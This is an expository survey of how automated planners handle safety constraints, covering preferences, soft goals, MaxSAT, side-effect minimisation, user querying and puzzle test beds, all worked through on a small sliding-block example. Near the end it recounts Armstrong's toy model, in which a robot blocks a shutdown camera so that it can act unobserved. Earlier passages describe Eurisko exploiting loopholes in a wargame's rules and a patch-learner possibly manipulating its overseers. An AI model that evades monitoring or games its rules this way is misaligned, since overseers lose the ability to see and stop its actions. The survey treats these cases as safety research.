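PDDL3 lets a designer mark a goal, a trajectory constraint or an action's precondition as a preference. The plan remains valid if it violates a preference, but the metric can charge for it. On the board, the designer could write:

`(preference still (always (fragile-at c2-1)))`

`(:metric minimize (+ (total-time) (* 2 (is-violated still))))`

If each move takes one unit of time, the three-move plan scores 5 and the careful plan 4.

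The expression *is-violated* records only whether a plan violates the preference, not by how much. Slides after the first add no penalty, so a plan that slides the fragile block ten times gets the same penalty of 2 as a plan that slides it once. On the tall board, the weight would have to exceed 2h − 4, twice the threshold that applies when each slide is penalised. To penalise every slide, the designer can put the preference in the precondition of the slide action, because Gerevini and Long count a precondition preference once for each occurrence of the action that violates it.

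The position of a quantifier matters for the same reason. Gerevini and Long's example is a preference that tourists visit Paris. If a single preference covers all the tourists, the count is 1 whether one of them misses Paris or all of them do. If each tourist has a separate preference, the count is the number who miss it. If a designer protects 20 fragile blocks with a single preference, disturbing the other 19 adds no penalty once the planner has disturbed the first.

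Weights can also have effects that are hard to see from the individual numbers. In another of Gerevini and Long's examples, a plan for a working day gets 5 points for every hour it takes, plus 4, 2 and 1 for violating each of three preferences, and lower scores are better. The best of the three plans they compare takes four hours and violates every preference, for a score of 27. The plan that satisfies all of them takes eight hours and scores 40. Violating all three preferences adds only 7 points, which is less than an extra hour and a half would add.

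### Turning soft goals into action costs

The designer can penalise each slide of the fragile block without a special planner, by raising the slide's cost from 1 to 1 + p. Conditions on the final state are harder to penalise because no single action is responsible for them. Keyder and Geffner (2009) showed how to turn such conditions into action costs too, in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*.

A *soft goal* g has a utility u(g), which a plan earns if g is true at the end. Keyder and Geffner's compiler adds a new hard goal g′ for each one, together with these actions:

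- *End* costs nothing and stops all ordinary actions for good.
- *Collect(g)* costs nothing, requires g to be true and achieves g′.
- *Forgo(g)* costs u(g), requires g to be false and achieves g′.

The last two are possible only after *end*, so every plan has to finish by collecting or forgoing each soft goal. The compiled plan's cost is the original cost plus the utility of the soft goals it forgoes. That equals the total utility of all soft goals minus the plan's net benefit, which is the utility it collects minus its original cost. The total is the same for every plan, so the compiled plan with the lowest cost has the highest net benefit.

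Suppose the soft goal is that the fragile block ends at (2,1), with a utility of 2. The three-move plan can't achieve this goal and has a cost of 5, while the careful plan achieves it at a cost of 4. The plan that moves the block aside and puts it back also has a cost of 4, because a soft goal, like a restore constraint, concerns only the final state. To penalise a disturbance during the plan, the designer can add a monitor and make "the monitor is still intact" the soft goal.

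The compiler handles conditions to avoid by rewarding their negations. It also fixes the order in which the plan deals with the soft goals. Without a fixed order, a plan with ten soft goals could finish in more than 3.6 million equivalent ways.

Keyder and Geffner tested the method on 180 problems from the 2008 planning competition, with 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory for each. The best planner with built-in support for soft goals found optimal plans for 71, while an ordinary cost-optimal planner solved 78 of the compiled versions. When plans did not have to be optimal, the planner LAMA found the best plan, or tied for it, on 97 of 110 compiled problems, compared with 34 for the best specialised planner.

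Some of this advantage came from the planners rather than the compilation. One specialised planner worked through roughly every subset of soft goals separately, and its ordinary counterpart also used a better search algorithm. Two other planners did about equally well on the original and compiled problems.

An earlier comparison by another team had favoured a specialised planner. Keyder and Geffner attributed that result partly to the ordinary planner's poor heuristic, which led to plans that gave up every soft goal. If those goals had been safety conditions, the planner would have returned valid plans that ignored all of them.

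### Penalties in weighted MaxSAT

*Weighted MaxSAT* adds penalties to SAT by dividing the clauses into hard clauses and weighted soft clauses. The solver must satisfy every hard clause and minimise the total weight of the soft clauses it violates. For the board, the clauses that describe the blocks are hard. Each possible slide at each step has a soft clause that is violated if the slide takes place, with weight 1 for the red block and 1 + p for the fragile block.

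Juma, Hsu and McIlraith, in *Exploiting MaxSAT for Preference-Based Planning*, mention that many solvers need a numeric weight even for hard clauses. The usual choice is any number greater than the sum of all the soft weights, which makes the weight an exact penalty. The designer can always compute this penalty because a formula with a fixed horizon has finitely many soft clauses.

The fixed horizon creates a different problem. A planner that stops at the first horizon with a solution never gets past horizon 3 on the board, so it shoves the fragile block even if p is a million. A hard constraint would make it continue to horizon 4. Juma and colleagues recognised that stopping early can miss a better plan, so their planner MSPlan can also keep trying longer horizons until its time runs out.

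They tested that version on 35 problems from the 2006 planning competition, allowing an hour for each. MSPlan solved 23 with one MaxSAT solver and 27 with another, while two heuristic search planners, HPlan-P and SGPlan5, solved 33 and 35. On one storage problem, the better of MSPlan's results had violations worth 76, compared with 94 for HPlan-P and 136 for SGPlan5. However, MSPlan took over 15 minutes on that problem, and SGPlan5 took a fraction of a second. On the largest storage problem, MSPlan's plan was the worst of the three. Tutorial slides from the 2013 ICAPS planning conference say that MaxSAT tends to be much harder than SAT in practice, depending on the soft clauses.

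In *Partial Weighted MaxSAT for Optimal Planning*, Robinson, Gretton and colleagues show how to tell when a longer horizon can't yield a lower-cost plan. At each horizon, their planner COS-P solves two formulas. The first gives the lowest-cost complete plan within that horizon. The second lets the plan continue past the horizon with simplified actions that never make a fact false, so the cost of its solution is a lower bound for longer plans. If the two costs are equal, the complete plan is optimal.

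With p = 2 on the board, the lowest-cost complete plan at horizon 3 has cost 5. The second formula has a solution of cost 4, which makes the first three moves of the careful plan and finishes with a simplified slide down. The planner therefore continues to horizon 4, where both formulas give a cost of 4. This proves that the careful plan is optimal.

Proving that a plan is optimal can take far longer than finding it. On one lift problem, COS-P spent 0.53 seconds on the formulas that produced the optimal plan and 1,453 seconds proving it optimal. A simple search without a heuristic solved the same problem in 0.04 seconds, although COS-P was about ten times faster than that search on some block-stacking problems. When safety depends on a penalty, the proof is part of the safety case, because a planner that runs out of time before finishing it may be left with a plan that violates the constraint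 unnecessarily.

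## Harms that the written constraints leave out

However strictly a planner enforces the written constraints, they give no protection against a danger that the designer overlooked or described wrongly.

### A patch that fails

Suppose the designer runs the planner without constraints on the 3 by 3 board and sees it push the fragile block into the centre. To stop this, the designer closes the centre cell to both blocks. The other eight cells form a ring, and the red block can go round it in either direction.

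| Plan | Moves | Slides of the fragile block |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile right, up; red right, right | 4 | 2 |
| Red up, up, right, right, down, down | 6 | 0 |

The planner returns a four-move plan that slides the fragile block twice instead of once. The patch also rules out the four-move route that leaves the fragile block alone, because that route goes through the centre. Avoiding the fragile block used to take one extra move and now takes two. If the designer had closed the centre only to the fragile block, the route that avoids it would at least have tied for the shortest.

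A second patch could ban the fragile block from the goal cell, (3,1). The fragile block then can't move out of the way along the bottom row, so the optimal plan is the six-move route. But the two patches protect the block only on this layout. If the fragile block starts at (1,2) and the red block has to reach (1,3), the planner slides the fragile block up and then right, which neither patch forbids, and sends the red block up the left column.

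Moving the fragile block caused the harm, but the designer had banned the places where it ended up. The rule "never slide the fragile block" would have worked on both layouts and allowed a four-move plan on each.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls this pattern the *nearest unblocked strategy*. When designers exclude one harmful solution, the system tends to find a similar one just outside the exclusion. One of his examples is an AI told to make people happy. If its designers forbid it to give people heroin, it will probably find another drug with much the same effect. He expects the problem to keep recurring under three conditions:

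1. The system chooses actions by searching for good outcomes, so whatever favoured the excluded solution also favours others like it.
2. The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described every relevant alternative to the excluded solution.
3. The system has no complete statement of what people value in that domain.

The board meets the first condition, as does any problem given to a cost-minimising planner. After a patch, the planner returns the lowest-cost plan that the patch still allows, even if it closely resembles the banned one. The new plan may be harmless, but it is more likely to be harmful if whatever kept the banned plan's cost low still applies. Here the fragile block stands on the shortest route, so plans that clear it away still have a low cost after the designer closes the centre.

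The board doesn't meet the second condition. It has 72 states and 48 slides, so a designer who bans at least one more state or slide with each patch can add at most 120 patches. Yudkowsky accepts that his argument doesn't apply to such cases. For example, in noughts and crosses, a program that must avoid the centre square can't find another square that works almost like the centre but falls outside the definition. Many finite puzzles are too large to check in this way, though.

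Whether the board meets the third condition depends on what the designer writes. Yudkowsky uses chess to show how a system can avoid this condition. Nobody can examine every game, but the rules define exactly which final positions are wins, so programmers don't need to keep adding patches against bad moves. The constraint "never slide the fragile block" is just as exact if moving that block is the only harm that matters, and it works on a board of any size.

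A designer can avoid the argument's conclusion if the domain is small enough to check or if they can state exactly what matters. In a small domain, the first patch can still fail, but there is a limit to how often the failure can recur.

The pattern has also appeared in a naval wargame whose written rules defined exactly which fleets were legal but not which designs the organisers would consider fair. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for the game, which required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders, so damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones from the rear. The organisers slowed these exchanges from 1982 onwards. By Lenat's account, their changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one for a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's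 agility.

### Learning from patches, or listing what is allowed

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggests that a system could learn the intention behind its patches, the rules its designers add after it causes harm. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they add another rule. The robot could infer from these rules that it should not break vases of any colour. Armstrong hopes that enough varied patches would let a system infer restrictions quite unlike any it had received. He leaves open whether it might instead learn to manipulate the person issuing the patches.

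One objection is that this works only when the intended rule is simpler than the unintended ones. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", so a learner that prefers simple rules would generalise correctly. But the designer's first patch on the board would mislead the same learner, because the simplest rule that fits it is "keep the centre empty". The learner would have better evidence if it also saw the plans that prompted the two patches, since both plans slide the fragile block.

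Yudkowsky prefers to restrict a system to a list of permitted strategies. On the original board, permitting only slides of the red block has the same effect as forbidding slides of the fragile one. The effects differ once the board contains something the designer didn't anticipate.

If someone puts a third block at (1,2), directly above the red block, the planner with the forbidden list finds a five-move plan that slides the new block up and takes the red block round the fragile one. With the permitted list, the red block can't move and no plan exists. The forbidden list gives the better result if the new block is scrap wood, but the permitted list does if it is glass.

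### Counting the changes

A planner can also discourage unlisted changes without banning them. Klassen and colleagues developed three ways to do this, each based on a different kind of side effect.

The simplest is a *fluent side effect*, where "fluent" means a fact that can change. With initial state I and goal G, a plan has a fluent side effect for each fact that:

- is true at the end but is in neither I nor G; or
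- is in I but false at the end.

A *fluent-preserving* plan has as few of these side effects as possible. The three-move plan on the original board has seven. Three facts become true: the fragile block is at (2,2), and (1,1) and (2,1) are empty. Four become false: the two blocks are no longer at their starting positions, and (2,2) and (3,1) are no longer empty. The careful plan has only three, all of which follow from moving the red block to its goal. The method therefore protects the fragile block without a written rule about it.

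Klassen and colleagues find such plans by treating the initial value of each fact outside the goal as a soft goal. They use Keyder and Geffner's compilation, with a cost of 1 for each soft goal that the plan forgoes. All other actions have zero cost, so plan length makes no difference. On the board, the careful plan ties with the plan that moves the fragile block aside and puts it back, and with plans that make unnecessary moves first. The designer could favour shorter plans by giving each move a cost of 0.01.

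The count also depends on how the designer describes the problem. If the description omits the facts about empty cells, the scores of seven and three become three and one. Each change counts equally unless the designer adds weights, so cracking a vase is treated as no worse than leaving a cell empty.

### Protecting what others can do

The other two kinds of side effect concern harm to other agents. Klassen and colleagues assume that one agent carries out its whole plan before any other agent acts.

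A plan has a *goal side effect* if it makes it impossible for another agent to reach a goal which that agent could have reached from the initial state. The designer lists pairs of an agent and a goal it might pursue, and gives each pair a weight. A plan's score is the total weight of the pairs it blocks, and a *goal-preserving* plan has the lowest possible score. If each weight is the probability that the agent will act next and pursue that goal, minimising the score maximises the chance that the next agent can still succeed.

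A plan has a *policy side effect* if it stops another agent from reaching a goal by following that agent's existing policy, which specifies the action to take in each state. The side effect occurs even if the agent could still reach the goal another way. A plan that makes a goal unreachable also blocks every policy that would have reached it.

Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot truck driving to a factory through a grid shared with a beaver and a raccoon. The truck leaks oil onto every cell it touches, and the animals can't enter oily cells. The beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals. But the truck can also clean up to three cells. In one plan that includes cleaning, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a new route, so the plan blocks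 one goal and two of the animals' three original policies.

The compilation for policies works backwards through each of the other agents' plans. It uses regression to find the conditions under which the last action of that plan would reach the goal, then the last two actions, and so on. If the state after the truck's plan meets any of these conditions, the other agent can carry out the rest of its own plan from that point, and the planner records this without adding to the total cost. Otherwise, the planner adds the weight of the blocked policy to the total cost.

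Preserving goals requires more work because the planner has to find the other agents' plans itself. Once the truck has reached the factory, an action called *clone* copies every fact. The planner then acts as the beaver and tries to reach the tree. If it succeeds, it records the goal as preserved, which adds nothing to the plan's cost. It then restores the copied state and tries the next goal. For any goal it can't reach, it adds that goal's weight to the cost. The finished plan therefore contains the truck's route followed by simulated actions that achieve each preserved goal, and the truck carries out only the route.

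Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the minimum plan cost for each compiled problem equals the lowest possible side-effect score.

### Results on twelve problems

Klassen and colleagues tested the truck problem and eleven others adapted from planning competitions, with aircraft, painting robots or hoists as the agents. Two of the twelve were copies of a storage problem with irrelevant objects added. The table shows the truck problem and the totals for the ten distinct problems, with all weights set to 1.

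| | Ordinary planning | Fluent-preserving | Policy-preserving | Goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck: goals blocked (of 3) | 3 | 3 | Not reported | 1 |
| Truck: policies blocked (of 3) | 3 | 3 | 1 | Not reported |
| Truck: planning time | 0.5 s | 20.2 s | 6.5 s | 38.0 s |
| Ten problems: goals blocked (of 27) | 6 | 4 | Not reported | 1 |
| Ten problems: policies blocked (of 52) | 40 | 33 | 11 | Not reported |

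Minimising the number of changed facts did little to help the other agents. In the truck problem, it reduced the number of fluent side effects from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals. In one floor-painting problem, the fluent-preserving plan changed two facts instead of the ordinary plan's six, but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable.

The other two methods protected what they were meant to, but the evidence on goals is limited. Ordinary planning blocked goals in only three of the ten problems, so there was little harm to prevent in the rest. Klassen and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and caution that the number of side effects depends heavily on each domain's details.

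All three methods increased planning time by a factor of about ten or more. Irrelevant objects made this much worse because the compiler grounded everything first. Tripling the number of objects in the storage problem raised the fluent-preserving planner's time from 7 to 164 seconds, and compilation time from about 1 to 50 seconds.

The methods consider only what others can do immediately after the plan ends. They don't account for a series of later goals or for agents who act at the same time as the planner. The designer also has to supply the goals in H, and protecting those goals could lead the planner to block goals that nobody listed. Klassen and colleagues point out that someone could reverse the method to deliberately find plans that restrict other agents.

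A goal-preserving planner can also overlook damage to the fragile block on the board. Anyone able to move the block can slide it back from the centre, so sliding it there does not obstruct anyone who wants it at (2,1). If the slide cracks the block, the planner takes the damage into account only if the model has a fact for cracks and some goal in H requires the block to be intact.

Some harms involve no physical damage. *Epistemic Side Effects*, by Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, extends the idea of side effects to changes in what people know or believe. For example, a robot that reorganises the kitchen cupboards may break nothing but leave the household unable to find things.

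### Why designers leave things out

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, describe six ways a person can end up giving a planner an incomplete goal:

- The person doesn't realise that the side effect could happen.
- The person misunderstands what a symbol in the model refers to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small".
- The model can represent the side effect, but the person doesn't know that.
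- The model has no symbol for the side effect.
- The model wrongly treats the side effect as impossible.
- The person expects the planner to fill the gaps with common sense, as another human would.

A designer who writes the model and the goal together has to think about most of these issues, but someone who uses a model learned from data may not. A learned model may contain many more facts than one built for a single task, however, so methods like those above could detect more side effects. The paper calls for safety benchmarks for planners, since the standard competition problems are written as if the goals covered everything people want.

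A person can also be wrong about the planner. *Goal Alignment* (2023) studies cases where a user chooses a goal while expecting a different plan from the one the planner will find. On the board, a user who believes the fragile block is glued down would see no need to protect it.

### Asking which changes matter

The planner could ask the user a single question to find out whether it may move the third block on the board. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, presents a method for choosing such questions. It divides the features of the environment into *free* features, which the robot may change; *locked* features, which it must not change; and *unknown* features, which it treats as locked until the user answers. The free features are therefore a permitted list that the user can extend.

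Their method allows actions with uncertain results. A linear program has a variable x(s, a) for the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later occurrences discounted. It maximises

Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the reward for that action. Other equations make the expected visits consistent with how the actions work. The safety constraint is x(s, a) = 0 for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

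To find out which questions could matter, the planner in effect patches its own plans in advance. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the planner works through these cases:

| Features the planner treats as locked | Best plan | Features the plan changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cross the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Move the first box and open a door | First box, door |
| Carpet, first box | Move the second box and open the door | Second box, door |
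| Carpet, both boxes | Walk round the boxes and open the door | Door |

Only these four features are worth asking the user about. The user might also care about a third box and another door in the building, but no optimal plan affects them, whatever the user answers. The algorithm can skip 11 of the 16 possible combinations of locked and unlocked features because their results are already known. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the number of relevant features.

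This procedure finds each nearest unblocked strategy before the robot acts. It works because the model lists every feature and the planner can calculate the best plan for each combination of answers. It would miss a harm that the model doesn't represent.

If the robot may ask about only a few features, the planner chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose a safe plan costs 10, crossing the carpet would reduce the cost to 4, moving a box would reduce it to 7, and the robot may ask about only one. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the box is free, so asking about the box would have saved 3. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is locked and the carpet is free, so asking about the carpet would have saved 6. The robot should therefore ask about the carpet.

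Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random 6 by 6 grids with ten carpets each. In every case they could check, it found a question as good as the one found by exhaustive search. A simpler greedy method did almost as well when the robot could ask about only a few features, but did worse when the robot could ask about more. They also note that a poor choice of question can't make the final plan unsafe, because the robot still changes only features it knows to be free. The robot may just miss a better plan.

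That version assumes the robot already has a safe plan and is searching for a better one. With the third block on the board, there may be no safe plan to start from. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

In one of their examples, two plans both change feature 1, and one also changes feature 2 while the other changes feature 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 when starting with a feature that is more likely to be free, because if feature 1 is locked, both plans fail and the robot can stop.

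Finding the best sequence of questions quickly becomes slow, and with 14 carpets the exact method took about 41 seconds per question. Two faster methods, which favour features that could settle the matter either way, needed nearly as few questions. Both versions of the work assume that the user's answer about one feature reveals nothing about another, so permission to move one box doesn't make permission to move the next any more likely.

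### What people can tell a planner

Later work lets planners use more kinds of questions and answers. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) combines several forms of feedback, including implicit feedback, and reduced side effects in four simulated domains. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) focuses its questions on features that earlier instructions left unclear and tells the user which features these are. In simulations and a user study, this recovered people's real preferences faster than standard questioning. However, errors in identifying the unclear features carry over into the questions.

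People may not know what they want until they see concrete options. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) makes this point about travel planning, where users write their requests before they have seen which flights, hotels and restaurants are available. It adds a step in which the planner and the user revise the request before the planner searches for a plan. Klassen and colleagues mention that the planner could instead offer several different plans and let the user pick one. The user might then avoid a side effect that the model can't represent, but would have to spend time comparing plans.

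Asking questions doesn't always help. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models could work out a user's unstated goals. They generated 500 planning problems, removed some of the goals from the version given to the planner, and showed the models a plan that the user expected. None of the four models asked a question unless the prompt told it to.

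When the researchers did prompt the models to ask questions, another language model answered on the user's behalf. Gemma then identified the full set of goals in 42–47% of block-stacking problems, up from 11–13%. But Qwen's results on planetary rover problems fell from 52% to 37% with one prompt and from 43% to 32% with another. After asking questions, both models more often added goals that the user didn't have. The stand-in user sometimes gave wrong answers and sometimes simply listed the goals, so the experiment is weak evidence about conversations with real people. Both models were also fairly small and open-weight, and stronger ones might do better.

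The user can sometimes remove the danger instead of describing it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. The paper proposes both learning from feedback and *environment shaping*, which means changing the robot's surroundings to reduce the harm, for example by rolling up the rug.

### Constraints that hold only in the model

A compliant plan can still cause harm when the world doesn't behave as the planner's model predicts, even if the designer has listed every harm that matters and no language model has mistranslated the constraints. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that any model of a complex setting will inevitably have some gaps, whether people write it or a machine learns it.

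One precaution is to model the ways an action can go wrong and require every possible result to be safe. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023), in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, added this to Tumato, a planner that computes a robot's next actions for every state in advance. Each action has one intended outcome and can have several alternative ones. The planner relies only on intended outcomes to reach the goal, but it allows an action only if all its outcomes satisfy the safety rules:

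allowed(a, s) ⇔ every possible outcome of a in s satisfies every safety rule

This margin also rules out moves that might do no harm. Suppose that when the red block slides on the board, it may also drift one cell to either side, unless the edge stops it, and that it must never hit the fragile block, which stays at (2,1). Sliding right from (1,2) is then forbidden, because the red block could drift down into (2,1).

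| Goal for red | Moves if slides are exact | Moves with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| (3,2) | 3 | 5, if no slide drifts |
| (3,1) | 4 | No safe policy |

To reach (3,2), the red block has to go along the top row or drop into the centre from above. The rule makes the original goal, (3,1), impossible because the last slide has to come down from (3,2) and could drift left into the fragile block. The rule forbids any slide that could do this, however rare the drift is.

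If the designer knew that each slide had a 1% chance of drifting to a given side, a risk budget would be more useful. Only the last slide is dangerous on the six-move route over the top, so that route has a 1% risk. The four-move route has two dangerous slides, so its risk is about 2%. Vermaelen and Holvoet recommend a probabilistic model when such figures are accurate, but they designed their method for rare failures whose probabilities nobody can estimate well.

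The paper's main example is a factory robot with a conveyor belt on top. The belt must be off whenever the robot is in the corridor or at its charger, because a running belt could drop a workpiece. Earlier versions of Tumato needed separate rules for every action that might switch the belt on or take the robot into the corridor. The new version needs one rule about states, and the planner works out which actions could break it. If the belt is running at a workstation, the planner stops it before the robot leaves instead of combining the two actions, because the robot might move before the belt stops.

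The planner took two to three seconds on this model, which has 32 states and 8 actions, and about 75 seconds on one with 2,688 states and 18 actions. The policy covers every state the designer considers possible, so the robot still has instructions after a slip or an outside disturbance. If the disturbance has left it in an unsafe state, the next action must restore safety. If any state has no such action, the planner returns no policy and reports the state to the designer, who can change the model or assume that the robot will never be in that state.

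The protection also depends on the robot's sensors, because separate software has to translate their readings into the model's states. It covers only the outcomes that someone has listed. If the red block can drift two cells instead of one, the five-move route is no longer safe, because a slide along the top row could carry the red block down into the fragile block.

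## Sliding-block games and other puzzles as test beds

A puzzle's written rules define it completely, so the planner's model can't be wrong about the world. A program can replay a plan move by move and count its violations without human judgement. If the puzzle is small enough, the program can also compare the plan with a proven optimum. When the optimum is known both with and without a constraint, the difference is exactly how much the constraint adds to the minimum plan length or cost.

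Puzzles differ in which safety questions they can pose, mainly because some let the player undo every move and others don't.

| Puzzle | Player can undo every move | Deciding whether a solution exists | Safety question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| River crossing | Yes | Easy at the usual sizes | Does the planner keep out of forbidden states that block the direct route? |
| 8-puzzle and 15-puzzle | Yes | Easy | Does it keep to the rules throughout a long plan? |
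| Rush Hour and other sliding-block games | Yes | PSPACE-complete | What does a constraint cost when detours are hard to find? |
| Sokoban | No | PSPACE-complete | Does it avoid permanent damage? |

### Puzzles with reversible moves

River-crossing puzzles are difficult because some states are forbidden. A farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of the three, and must never leave the goat alone with the wolf or the cabbage. Each of the four can be on either bank, which gives 16 states, and the rule forbids six of them. The rule lengthens the shortest plan from five crossings to seven, because the farmer has to bring the goat back once.

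In the river-crossing puzzle, the farmer can always row back with the same load, so the puzzle can't test whether a planner avoids permanent damage. The same is true of any puzzle with reversible moves whose constraints apply only to single states. If a compliant plan exists from the start, one also exists from every state the planner can reach without a violation, because the planner can retrace its moves. Budgets and rules about sequences can create traps, states from which no compliant plan exists, because retracing a move doesn't restore the resources the planner has used or erase what it has done.

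The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and a gap on a 3 by 3 board, and the 15-puzzle is the 4 by 4 version. Each move slides a tile into the gap. *Attacking the n-puzzle using SAT solvers* (Edixhoven, 2016) recounts that the player can reach exactly half of the arrangements from any start. In the 1880s, wealthy Americans offered up to $1,000 for a solution to a 15-puzzle in which only tiles 14 and 15 had changed places. No solution exists, because every move swaps the gap with a tile and, on a board coloured like a chessboard, takes the gap to a cell of the other colour. Returning the gap to its corner therefore takes an even number of swaps, but exchanging two tiles takes an odd number.

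Anyone testing a constraint has to check first that the puzzle can be solved without it, or they may blame the constraint for a failure that was certain anyway. A mild-looking constraint can also rule out nearly all the reachable arrangements. Suppose the centre tile of the 8-puzzle must never move. The player could otherwise reach 20,160 arrangements with this tile in the centre, but under the rule the other seven tiles can only circulate round the edge in a fixed order, which leaves 56.

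A parity check shows whether an arrangement of a sliding-tile puzzle can be solved, but deciding whether it can be solved within a given number of moves is NP-complete when the board can be any size.

General sliding-block games, with blocks of different shapes, are harder still. Spaans (2009), in *Solving sliding-block puzzles*, notes that deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, even if every block is a domino and only one has to reach a given place. Flake and Baum proved the same in 2002 for Rush Hour, where cars and lorries move only lengthways and one car has to leave through a gap in the wall. The proofs use arrangements of blocks that work like parts of a logic circuit.

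These results concern boards of unlimited size, and a computer solves the usual 6 by 6 Rush Hour quickly. But the results imply that shortest solutions can become extremely long as boards grow, because a polynomial bound on their length would put the problem in NP, which most researchers believe is smaller than PSPACE. Spaans describes a 5 by 5 puzzle, The Devil's Nightcap, that has about half a million reachable positions and needs 888 steps.

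Reversibility also lets a breadth-first search of a puzzle discard older layers, because checking the most recent ones is enough to recognise repeated positions. This remains true if some states are forbidden, but not if a rule makes some slide one-way.

Spaans also saved time by never letting the main block move away from its goal. A shortcut like this can conflict with a safety rule. On the 3 by 3 board, the careful plan starts by moving the red block away from its goal, so the shortcut would discard that plan and keep the one with the shove.

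### Sokoban and permanent damage

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes through a maze to marked cells but can't pull them. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) lists two kinds of trapped state, a box in a corner and a box against a wall from which it can't reach any target. A short plan can therefore leave a box in a position that no later move can correct.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, give an example with a model that plans from images. When it had to make four moves before looking at the board again, it miscounted its pushes and got a box stuck in a corner. A version that could choose when to look checked the board straight after the risky push and solved the puzzle. In a sliding puzzle, the model could have undone the same miscount by reversing its moves. But choosing when to look raised the success rate by 15.6 percentage points on sliding puzzles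 and by only 3.1 on Sokoban, so the benefit didn't come mainly from avoiding irreversible mistakes.

Ordinary Sokoban is a poor test for side effects because the goal is to move the boxes into place. A planner that gets a needed box permanently stuck can't reach the goal, so minimising cost is enough to prevent this. A side-effect test needs objects that aren't part of the goal. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses Sokoban variants in which the agent collects two or three coins and the same number of boxes stand in the way. The agent can reach the coins sooner by pushing boxes into places they can never leave.

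### SAT solvers and search on the same puzzles

Edixhoven translated the 8- and 15-puzzles into SAT and compared the results with A*. On 100 random 8-puzzles, A* took an average of 4 milliseconds to find a shortest solution, while the fastest SAT version took 5 seconds. The 15-puzzle comparison used a single board with a 47-move solution. A* solved it in less than 0.1 seconds, while the SAT version took nearly six hours using 64 processor threads. The gap partly reflects the implementation, because A* had a heuristic designed for this puzzle and a slow interpreted program wrote the SAT formulas.

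SAT performed best on *A Good Snowman Is Hard to Build*, a game in which the player rolls snowballs round a grid and stacks them into snowmen. In *A Good Snowman is Hard to Plan*, Bofill, Borralleras and colleagues (2023) wanted solutions proven optimal so that level designers could tell whether players might find a much easier solution than the intended one. They gave each method an hour and 16 GB of memory per level.

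| Method | Levels solved (of 51) |
|---|---|
| SAT, with each walking move as a step | 27 |
| SAT, with a check that the character can reach the ball | 43 |
| SAT, with no walking and no check | 43, but only 19 plans valid |
| Best PDDL planner, with walking moves | 29 |
| Same PDDL planner, with the check as an axiom | 23 |

Most moves in a solution are just walking. The best encoding leaves these out and requires only a free path to the place from which the character pushes, which makes plans much shorter.

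Writing that requirement in SAT takes care. The obvious rule is that a cell is reachable if the character is there or if a neighbouring cell is reachable. A PDDL planner handles this correctly as an axiom, because it treats a fact as false unless something makes it true. A SAT solver can satisfy the rule by marking two neighbouring cells as reachable from each other, even if neither is connected to the character. Bofill and colleagues avoided this by making the solver mark out a path in which each end has exactly one neighbour on the path and every other cell has exactly two. A designer who encodes a safety rule such as "an escape route always exists" in SAT would face the same problem.

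When the encoding omitted the check, the solver returned 43 plans, but 24 of them would have required the character to get past an obstacle. Omitting this constraint did not save time overall.

In *Plotting*, Espasa, Miguel and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap on a video game in which the player fires coloured blocks into a grid to remove others. SAT and constraint solvers solved almost all of the largest levels within an hour, while the best planner solved about 30%. The original game lets a player escape from a dead end by giving up a life. Espasa and colleagues instead forbade dead ends, which left some levels with no solution.

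The results on these games depend on how well each method suits the puzzle. The sliding puzzles have an excellent heuristic, while the rules of the two video games are awkward to write in PDDL. None of the three comparisons varied a safety constraint to measure its effect.

### The robot that blocks the camera

In all of these puzzles, the constraint applies to the true state of the board. Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015) instead describes a block world where enforcement depends on a camera. A robot can push six blocks around a small grid with a hole in the bottom right corner. The designers want one block in the hole. The camera looks along the bottom row, and a simple controller switches the robot off as soon as the camera detects a block in the hole.

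The robot can earn a reward of 1 and no more, with a tiny penalty for each step. But because of noise, each block in the hole has only a 99% chance of triggering the reward. With n blocks, the chance is

1 − 0.01ⁿ

One block gives 0.99 and two give 0.9999. The robot therefore does better if it first pushes a block in front of the camera, puts others in the hole unobserved, and then pushes in the block that was blocking the camera.

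The step penalty determines how many blocks the robot adds. A second block adds 0.0099 to the expected reward, so it is worth adding if the total penalty for the extra steps is less than that. The sixth adds only about 0.0000000001, so the robot fills the hole completely only if the step penalty is almost zero.
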